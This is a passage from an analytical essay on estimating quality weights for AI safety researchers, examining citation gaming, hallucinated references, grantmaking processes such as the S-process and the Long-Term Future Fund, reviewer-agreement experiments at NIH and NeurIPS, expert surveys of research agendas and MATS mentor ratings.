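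Removing self-citations still leaves citations between friends who cite each other. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, matched 9,431 authors who mostly published in low-impact journals with authors of similar productivity in high-impact ones. The low-impact group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, though the rates were small (0.40% of citations, compared with 0.06%), and had 4.7 times the rate of mutual citation. The researchers flagged 277 authors as extreme cases. The largest cluster had 23 people, and those at its edge cited those in the centre.

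Spanakis and colleagues looked for people who cite their co-authors, receive citations in return and draw on a narrow set of sources. These warning signs would be hard to use in AI safety, because fifteen honest researchers working on an agenda that nobody else studies would show all of them. Spanakis and colleagues say that their labels describe network positions and do not imply misconduct.

Researchers using language models have unintentionally cited works that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and obscure sources had always made some references impossible to match, so the team measured the increase in unmatched references over the rate before language models became common. They estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 references to non-existent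 works in 2025. On the main preprint server for physics and computer science, the excess had reached 0.39% of references by August 2025.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total. *GhostCite* (2026) finds invalid citations in 1.08% of papers at AI venues. Across all the venues in that study, 89% of the affected papers had only one invalid citation.

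References to non-existent papers can raise an author's citation count. When Ibrahim and colleagues listed non-existent papers by an author they had invented, Google Scholar indexed the papers and added their citations to the author's total. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in false references have on average 58% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. Genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, which suggests that language models recommend people who are already well known. Because false references are still well under 1% of the total in most collections, this bias in genuine references probably distorts weights more than false references do.

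### Reordering a field of 300 people

A small field is much easier to distort than science as a whole. Suppose 300 people work in a field, the median researcher has 100 citations, and about two-thirds have between 30 and 330. (The counts are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in natural logarithms.) Near the middle of this field, one extra citation moves a person up by about one place. The table shows the effect of buying 50 citations for $300, the price Ibrahim and colleagues paid.

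| Starting rank | Citations before | Citations after | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225th | 45 | 95 | 156th |
| 150th | 100 | 150 | 110th |
| 75th | 225 | 275 | 60th |
| 30th | 466 | 516 | 26th |

Two friends could get the same result without paying if each wrote five papers and cited ten of the other's works in every one. The median and spread are assumptions. If the median were 300 citations, the median researcher would gain only about 15 places. Junior and mid-career researchers are the most exposed, and their weights are also the hardest to check by reputation.

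On these assumptions, all 300 people have about 62,000 citations between them, so 50 bought citations add less than 0.1% to the field's total. Even if 30 people each bought 50, the total would rise by only 2.4%. Bought citations can mislead a funder who is choosing between applicants, but they would hardly affect a donor's estimate of how neglected the field is. Whether the donor counts 72 papers a year or 7,500 matters much more to that estimate.

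A funder could guard against inflated citation counts by using a stricter database, such as Scopus, which reviews the journals it includes. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched from Google Scholar to Scopus, five suspicious authors lost 96% of their peak-year citations, while similar authors with normal records lost 43%. In AI safety, the switch would also discard citations from preprints, company reports and policy papers, where much of the field's discussion takes place.

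## Funders' evaluations of grants

Grantmakers have to judge much of the work that citation databases miss, including research that nobody has done yet. They can read an unpublished plan, call an applicant's former supervisor and ask the applicant what she will do if her first idea fails. Their decision can leave up to four kinds of evidence: the amount of the grant, the reviewers' scores, a written case for funding and a later review of the results.

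### From a grant to a weight

Suppose a funder believes that grant *g* bought an amount of progress *V*<sub>g</sub> and paid for *T*<sub>g</sub> researcher-years. If a reference grant bought *V*<sub>0</sub> with *T*<sub>0</sub> researcher-years, the quality weight of the people on grant *g* is

$$w_g = \frac{V_g/T_g}{V_0/T_0}$$

Funders usually publish the amount of a grant but not *V*, so an analyst might use the amount instead. The weight then becomes the ratio of the two grants' costs per researcher-year. If $300,000 pays two researchers for a year in San Francisco and another $300,000 pays five in Prague, each San Francisco researcher gets 2.5 times the weight of each Prague researcher, even if the funder thought all seven equally good.

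Fellowships for PhD students show why grant size may be a poor measure of quality. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes an award of about $1,245,000 over five years to seven students, or about $178,000 each. The total is an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. The 2021 class received $250,000 per student and the 2022 class $167,000. Weighting by these amounts would rate the 2021 fellows 1.5 times as highly as the 2022 fellows, though tuition or the years left in each degree could easily explain the gap.

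Even a funder's honest estimate of a grant's value may be the wrong quantity to use as a quality weight. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* asked about the value of the grants, not the projects, because other donors might have paid for some of the projects anyway. If a project had a 90% chance of being funded anyway, the grant's expected value was only about a tenth of the project's, but the researchers' quality weight should reflect the whole project.

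### How AI safety funders decide

At Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a staff member called the grant investigator examines a proposal and makes the case for it. For the 2018 fellowship, a colleague wrote the public write-up and the investigator reviewed it, so outsiders see only a colleague's summary of the reasons. According to the write-up, the seven fellows beat more than 170 other applicants on academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in AI's long-term effects, but it includes no comparison among the seven.

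Open Philanthropy once considered deciding how to divide money between causes by having every interested staff member estimate the key parameters, then summarising the medians and the main disagreements. The funders would still make the final decision. An analyst would find the staff estimates much more useful than the resulting budgets.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants to individuals and groups, has relied on a committee. In its spring 2019 round, members scored applications from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and abstained when they had a conflict of interest. They then discussed the applications that at least one member supported. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) report describes this process as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. The round led to 21 grants worth $875,150.

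Such votes are easier to compare than dollar amounts, but a project with +4 need not be twice as valuable as one with +2, because a zero means only that the member does not care whether the fund makes the grant. The amount of money available also affects who gets a grant. During that round the fund unexpectedly received about $715,000, more than four-fifths of what it eventually paid out, and reopened applications for two weeks.

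The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Several evaluators, called recommenders, each draw a curve for every organisation they want to support. Each curve shows how the value of another dollar depends on how much the organisation has already received. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates how the money would be distributed, and the recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

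The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 12 recommenders, six on the main track and three each on the fairness and freedom tracks. Together they recommended $34.3 million. For 2026 the fund kept these tracks, added separate rounds on three themes, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Recommenders must skim every application that passes an initial screen but need not evaluate each one fully.

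### An S-process with two recommenders

Suppose a funder gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, $55,000 each to divide among three organisations. Each counts the money the other has already given. In the table, *x* is the amount an organisation has received so far, in thousands of dollars.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the next dollar to Ana | 10 − *x*/10 | 6 − *x*/50 | 15 − *x* |
| Value of the next dollar to Ben | 0 | 6 − *x*/50 | 15 − *x* |
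| Final grant | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the last dollar to Ana | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average value per dollar to Ana | 7.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Average value per dollar to Ben | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |

Both recommenders start with R, because its first dollar is worth 15. Once R has $10,000, its next dollar is worth only 5. Ana gives P $50,000, after which its next dollar is also worth 5 to her. Her last $5,000 and all of Ben's money go to Q and R.

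R gets the smallest grant although both recommenders think it makes the best use of money. P and Q get equal grants, but Ana values P's work more than Q's, and Ben considers P's work worthless. Ana values the last dollar given to each organisation equally, because otherwise she would move money from one to another. The same will be true of any funder who allocates money well by her own standards, so the amounts alone are not enough to tell which work she values most.

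An analyst can calculate quality weights from these curves. If a dollar buys the same research time everywhere and Q is the reference, R has a weight of 10/5.5, or 1.8, on both Ana's and Ben's curves. P has a weight of 1.4 on Ana's curve and zero on Ben's. An analyst could ask recommenders for their own curves, which the fund allows them to share if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

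If the funder had instead averaged the two recommenders' curves and spent the same $110,000, P would have received about $14,000 and Q about $85,000. The real S-process mostly avoids such averaging because its designers want it to favour projects that excite at least one recommender. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it. The fund also includes a simulated recommender that uses the average curves, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the money that year.

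Funding projects on the strength of their most enthusiastic recommender makes sense when a few projects produce most of the value, but it also favors projects that one recommender overrated by chance. If 12 independent recommenders, each with a reliability of 0.2, score a project of exactly average merit, the highest score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which would put the project in the top 7% of that recommender's list. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because real recommenders talk to one another and look closely at only some applications.

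### What the published amounts reflect

Quality weights based on grant amounts can depend on the size of the funder's budget. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1,607,000 and METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, $548,000. Weighted by these amounts, MIRI would count almost three times as much as METR. The fund also used the recommenders' curves to simulate a larger budget. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that an extra $15 million would have brought METR another $1,210,000 and MIRI only $160,000, for totals of about $1.76 million each.

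The conditions attached to the money also matter. About $1.4 million of MIRI's total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges, to reflect the outside money a pledge might attract. Many groups receive an advance, called a speculation grant, before the main evaluation. If the advance exceeds the final recommendation, they keep the difference. The Center for AI Safety had an advance of about $434,000 and a recommendation of $289,000.

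Recommended amounts change greatly from year to year. The table compares the 2025 recommendations with those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | 30 |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | 12 |
| METR | $204,000 | $548,000 | 2.7 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $289,000 | 0.45 |
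| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 | 0.25 |

The growth in the total, by a factor of 1.8, explains little of the change in individual grants. The organisations' needs also changed, other donors came and went, and a partly different group of recommenders took part. The 30-fold increase in MIRI's grant and the fall in the Center for AI Safety's to a quarter of its earlier size therefore do not mean that their staff's productivity changed by the same factors. The fund tells applicants that a past grant does not guarantee another one.

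Differences between the tracks are also hard to interpret. PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, received $1,002,000 from the freedom track and $12,000 from the main track. The main-track recommenders may have had a low opinion of PIBBSS, or they may have liked it but seen that others were already funding it.

Donors also have a reason to wait for one another. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 that builds on S-process software, says that everyone in non-profit funding wants to go last because that leaves them more money for projects that only they value. Two donors on the platform who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million in total and the other $5 million, they would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project, a difference that reflects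 only the size of their budgets.

### How well reviewers agree

Scores avoid some of these problems if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones. The best-known test of this used applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications for cancer research under the usual NIH procedure. The estimated reliability of the preliminary scores was zero. Two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses justified a given score.

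The sample made agreement difficult, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Suppose one reviewer has a reliability of 0.3 across all the applications a funder receives. If a study includes only the best fifth, the variance in real quality falls by almost 80% while the reviewer's errors stay the same size, and reliability drops to 0.09. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee made this argument in *When zero may not be zero* (2021). They found reliabilities above 0.6 across the full range of applications to the NIH and another American review body, but the estimates often fell to zero when they kept only the top applications.

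Funders' scores can separate promising applications from hopeless ones more reliably than they can rank the applications that won funding. An analyst who wants quality weights for funded AI safety groups needs that ranking, which is the harder task. She could reasonably use the scores to sort applications into two or three broad classes and ignore smaller differences.

Reviewers do not always agree well, even when they assess the full range of applications. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed about 15,000 reviews of 4,000 British social science proposals and found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores. Reviewers nominated by the applicants were too generous, and their scores did not correlate with those of independent reviewers. This is a serious concern for AI safety, where the few people who understand a proposal are often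 the ones the applicant would nominate.

Discussion can make reviewers seem to agree more than they do. In an earlier paper on the same project, Pier and colleagues (2017) assigned reviewers to four panels that separately discussed the same pool of applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. This suggests that reviewers converged more through deference than through shared facts. A funder that uses one panel sees only the increased agreement within it.

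*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane et al., 2022) reports two field experiments on how reviewers respond to one another's scores. The experiments took place during real grant competitions at a research university, where 369 evaluators assessed 97 projects. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw other scores and could then revise her own. The experimenters varied whether the other scores were higher or lower than hers. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also paid more attention to a proposal's weaknesses.

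The British data fit this pattern, although they come from ordinary funding decisions rather than an experiment. A single negative review cut an otherwise highly rated proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%. A committee that shares its scores may therefore give low weights to unusual work, even if several members liked it at first. The S-process offers some protection because a critic cannot veto a grant by giving it a low value, but she can still persuade its supporters to lower their curves.

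Some funders have responded to noisy scores by drawing lots. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers first remove unsuitable applications, and the council selects at random from the rest. In a survey of applicants, 63% of the 126 respondents found the lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% favoured one for other types of grant. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for applications so close to the funding line that its reviewers cannot reliably separate them.

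These trials suggest that when two applications are close enough for a lottery, an analyst should give both teams the same weight, whichever one gets the money. They do not show whether the winners did better or worse research than a committee's choices would have. A lottery also creates a fair comparison between funded and unfunded researchers of similar promise, which can help test whether grant scores predict later output.

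### Reviews of past grants

A later review can use results that the original committee could not have known. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere used public information to check the outcomes of two rounds of grants after at least two years.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
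| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. He could not judge another six, which had received more than a third of the money. Depending on how those six turned out, the share among all 23 could be between 48% and 74%. He left out five more because of a perceived conflict of interest.

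The ratings cannot serve as quality weights, because they compare each grant with what Sempere expected of it. One good paper from a student may therefore be rated higher than three from an established team. Sempere also worked alone and did not interview most grantees. For such reviews to provide weights, two or more reviewers would need to compare each result with the same reference work, without knowing the original votes.

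Some grants have no public report for outsiders to review. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees (16%), who received $1.4 million in total, asked it not to publish reports on them. If people doing sensitive work are more likely to ask for privacy, public reviews will miss more of that work than of other research.

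### What employers would pay to keep a hire

Employers see a researcher's work more closely than most funders do. In surveys in 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked leaders of organisations connected with effective altruism, including some that work on AI safety, roughly how much extra money an organisation would need to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Many answers were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire and in the millions for a senior one.

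A skill weight based on how much an organisation would need to be paid to give up each researcher depends on whether salaries are counted. Suppose an organisation would need $1.5 million to give up a senior researcher and $300,000 to give up a junior one, a ratio of five to one. If it would also save their salaries, these figures cover only what each researcher is worth beyond her pay. Adding back three years' pay at $150,000 and $80,000 a year gives $1,950,000 and $540,000, and the ratio falls to 3.6.

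Comparisons between organisations are worse, because they mix the value of the researcher with the value of money to each organisation. A group with five years of savings might ask for $3 million to give up a researcher because it has little use for more cash, while a group about to miss its payroll might accept $200,000 for someone equally good. The ratio between two people in the same organisation avoids this problem, because money is worth the same to the organisation in both answers.

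The question is also about someone the organisation has already chosen, trained and come to depend on. Losing her would mean another search and a delay to her projects, so she is worth more to the employer than the next person it might hire. Leaders may also exaggerate to persuade donors that their staff are valuable, and they lose nothing by doing so because nobody will offer them the money. These answers are best treated as rough evidence that managers see large differences in skill. They are not evidence of relevance to a problem unless the manager's goals match the analyst's.

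### Who gets seen and who decides

Public grant records contain almost nothing about rejected work. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, which implies about 550 rejections. Many of those applicants probably continued their research with other money or in their spare time. Giving them a weight of zero would understate effective effort, while the average weight of the successful applicants would probably overstate it.

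A rejection can also have little to do with quality. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications. He wrote that many of the others had great ideas, but the programme ran out of money, had conflicts of interest or couldn't examine them in enough depth. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applications normally need a speculation grant before recommenders have to consider them. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one, so the curves mostly cover applications that others had already selected.

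When grants are weighted by money, one funder's opinion can dominate the result. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records $26 million from 11 funders, with 89% of the money coming from Coefficient Giving. Counting each funder as one endorsement would give 11, but weighting them by money would mostly repeat a single organisation's view. The database also includes a review that rates the centre's need for funding as high and the reviewer's confidence as medium. Having those two ratings separately is more useful for a quality weight than having another dollar figure.

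Dependence on a few donors also ties grant amounts to financial markets. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, and Anthropic did so in November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, hold much of their wealth in AI. Rising share prices could double every grant without any researcher getting better, so comparisons across years should at least adjust for each funder's total budget.

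Applicants describe their work in terms that funders like. Lightcone Commons says there are very few reliable signs of a good grant and even fewer that are hard to game. It also complains that applicants have to reframe the same project for each funder. Sometimes funders say in advance what they want to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, for example, invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and lists the kinds it wants. Such programmes can direct people to neglected problems, but a grant from one is partly evidence that the applicant followed the funder's agenda.

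Researchers disagree about whether these incentives lead to better work. Braun (2026) argued in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research on AI safety. Buck Shlegeris replied that one ambitious line of work, interpretability, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. A funder who shares Shlegeris's view would give low weights to many skilled interpretability researchers, and applicants would learn to propose other work.

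Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. This rewards evaluators whose judgement donors trust, but also those who tell donors what they already believe. The platform gives donors records of past evaluations, which could help them tell the two apart, although the value of most AI safety grants will remain unknown for years.

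The same people often advise several funders or move between funders and the groups they fund. Zvi Mowshowitz was a freedom-track recommender for Tallinn in 2024 and 2025 and wrote the review of the Tarbell Center. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he said he would also evaluate grants in that platform's first round. A group he supported in all three places would have only one person's endorsement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who worked for OpenAI and then for the philanthropic adviser Longview before co-founding an AI evaluation group.

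Funded groups also supply evaluators. MIRI received a small S-process grant in 2024, and its chief executive and president were both main-track recommenders in 2025. The process's conflict rules bar recommenders from funding their own organisations, which may partly explain why MIRI got only $46,000 from the main track but $1,561,000 from the freedom track. The rules do not stop recommenders from favouring an approach they share with their colleagues or underrating a rival approach. Outsiders can check for such ties only if they know who the recommenders are, and three of the 12 in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

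## Researchers rating each other's work

Funders often consult researchers before deciding on a grant. An analyst can ask researchers for ratings directly, so that the ratings don't reflect the budgets, matching pledges and other donors' decisions that affect grant sizes. She then has to choose whether they will rate papers, people or whole research agendas.

A rating of a paper mostly reflects how sound, original and clear it is. This is evidence of skill, *s*, though a paper rarely shows how many hours it took. A rating of a person is also evidence of skill, and can account for unpublished work and help given to colleagues. A rating of an agenda is evidence of relevance, *r*.

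Confusing a researcher's productivity with the value of her work can badly distort her weight. Suppose she achieves three times as much per hour as the reference worker, on an agenda one-tenth as useful as the reference agenda. Her weight should be 0.3. If a colleague who rates "the value of her work" already allows for the weak agenda and answers 0.3, an analyst who multiplies that by the agenda's relative usefulness (*r* = 0.1) will give her 0.03.

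### Two committees for the same paper

The best tests of whether researchers agree concern papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees and divided the reviewers at random. Each committee had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a paper.

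The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and compares them with those from 2014.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Conflicts expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
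| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review. Acceptance is still some evidence of quality. In 2021, a paper one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, about three times the chance of a paper the first had rejected.

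Many of the conflicts involved borderline papers. The 2021 chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the member said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the member stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the member thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

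The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one if the choices had been random. This matters for quality weights because a few contributions may hold most of a field's value, as they did in the valuations that Moss reanalysed, and conference committees seem least able to agree on which ones those are.

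The correlations also show how reliable a single reviewer is. The committees' average scores in 2021 correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. A committee usually had four reviewers, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.25 for a single reviewer. If committees had three reviewers, the single-reviewer figure would be 0.31. Both figures are close to those for grant applications.

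Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure from a statistical model of the 2014 scores. They split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they removed strictness, about half of the remaining variation was subjective, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.5.

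They regarded this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but 0.5 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers, and averages of three independent reviewers should have correlated at 0.75. Their simulation also predicted that 63% of accepted papers would survive a second review. The observed figure was 50%, although the small sample could explain that gap. One likely reason agreement was lower than predicted is that reviewers who discuss a paper move towards one another, and in a model of this kind, that convergence looks the same as shared recognition of quality.

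Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). Huang instead used 134,912 public reviews to simulate second committees for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. These figures are probably too low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

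A funder should therefore put little weight on whether an applicant has one NeurIPS paper or none. The noise matters less when estimating effective effort for a whole field, because it mostly averages out across hundreds of papers. But the committees judged contributions to machine learning, so *r* would remain unknown even if their scores were perfectly consistent.

### Scores and later citations

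Cortes and Lawrence also tested validity by correlating each paper's average score with the logarithm of its citation count seven years later.

| Papers | Rating | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence in the review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected, later found online | Quality | 0.22 |

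Among accepted papers, the quality score had essentially no relationship with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Reviewers still badly misjudged some rejected papers, the most cited of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Part of the difference between 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. The same effect lowered agreement among reviewers of funded NIH applications. If scores are normally distributed and the top quarter of papers are accepted, a relationship that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would produce about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so the narrow range probably explains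 only part of the drop.

Reviewers' confidence predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. If so, colleagues rating each other's work could also give a clear writer a higher skill weight than an equally productive researcher who writes badly. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because other people can build on work they understand.

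### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer, but they have a reason to rate them highly. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors during the 2021 conference to predict each paper's chance of acceptance and to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. The researchers received predictions for 26.7% of author-paper pairs.

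Authors' median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, even though the question included a recent acceptance rate of about 21%. The actual rate was 25.8%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate. Above that, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted, so an author who was 90% sure did no better than one who was 50% sure.

Rankings avoid this problem, because an author cannot place all her papers first. When a committee accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time. Random ranking would give 50% in both cases.

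Rastogi and colleagues take this disagreement between co-authors as a sign that papers may have no single true quality for reviewers to find. The co-authors still agreed with each other more than reviewers do. If opinions are normally distributed, two people who order 32% of pairs of papers differently have opinions that correlate at about 0.54, roughly twice the correlation between two individual reviewers. This comparison is rough, since co-authors could declare ties and had probably talked about their papers.

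An author's ranking of her own papers can help an analyst choose which of them to examine, but it cannot show whether her best paper is better than someone else's worst. Under the 2026 rules of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, a large gap between an author's ranking and the reviewers' scores only flags a paper for more attention from area chairs.

### Surveys of AI safety agendas

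From December 2024 to March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed specialists on how much whole lines of research would reduce the risk from AI. Conference reviewers rarely address this question. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports usable answers from 53 of the 515 researchers invited, or about 10%. The survey listed 105 technical areas, and respondents rated only those they knew.

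Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. This score is closer to *r* than either average because it combines the value of success with the progress that money can buy.

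The highest score, 21.25, went to research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and monitoring of AI agents also scored well, while work on the mathematical theory of deep learning came near the bottom. The ranking is fragile because few people rated each area. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have dropped to sixth place. Another 29 areas, including everything on fairness and privacy, had too few ratings to get a score.

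The scores also cannot serve directly as relevance weights. The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness models gave research on trojans, or backdoors, ten times the weight of research on adversarial robustness. In the survey, the nearest matching areas scored 14.06 and 9.75, a ratio of 1.4. The respondents did not necessarily think the Center's ratio was too high, because someone who believes that one area matters ten times as much as another may still agree strongly that both would significantly reduce risk, and give both a five. An analyst who wants ratios therefore has to ask for them directly, as Sempere did.

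Respondents may also have favoured their own areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate what they knew best. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check for this bias. The ratings are also nearly two years old, and rapid progress in AI since then has probably changed what $10 million can achieve.

An earlier survey is mainly of historical interest. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The questions covered demographics, personality traits and opinions on topics in the field. The company AE Studio ran the survey, publicised it openly and donated to alignment organisations in return for participation. Nobody knows how many people saw the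 invitation, so there is no meaningful response rate.

### Ratings of named researchers

No public survey appears to have asked researchers across AI safety to rate the work of named colleagues. Sempere's experiments did something similar for a few works and grants, but each had only six participants. The closest equivalent for rating people is a private exercise at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

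MATS received 87 applications from people wanting to mentor in its winter 2024–25 programme. It invited about 30 people from research groups, AI companies, think tanks and funders to act as advisers, and 12 were available. They rated applicants from 1 to 10, stated their confidence and declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research directions.

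If each adviser is as reliable as a NeurIPS reviewer, with ρ = 0.25, four independent ratings have a combined reliability of 0.57. That is enough to separate strong applicants from weak ones, but many applicants near the cut-off could have been either accepted or rejected. The ratings also combined research direction with ability as a mentor, so they would not isolate *s* or *r* even if MATS published them. For example, interpretability researchers made up 28% of applicants but 18% of accepted mentors, and the advisers may have thought less of the agenda or of those particular applicants.

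Much more is public about how mentors rate their trainees. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website, uses records from several cohorts in which mentors scored each trainee on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort.

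The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Some of the overlap between scores could be real, since a committed trainee may work harder and learn more. Either way, mentors' scores do little to help an analyst separate skill from anything related to relevance. Multiplying skill scores by commitment scores would largely count the same impression twice.

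Mentors also use a narrow part of the scale. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts. In the latest cohort, a quarter of trainees scored below 6.75 and a quarter above 8.25. If an analyst used the ratings as weights, a trainee rated 8.25 would count only 1.2 times as much as one rated 6.75. MATS reported that for 94% of trainees in an earlier programme, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the trainee continuing their research at 7 or higher. A reader replied that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral, which would mean that the other 6% had failed.

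Raters also differ in how strict they are. NeurIPS reviewers each score several papers that others also score, which let Cortes and Lawrence estimate each reviewer's strictness and correct for it. MATS has roughly 100 mentors for 120 trainees, so most mentors rate only one or two trainees, and those trainees often have no other rater. This makes it hard to tell whether a trainee with a low score is weak or has a strict mentor.

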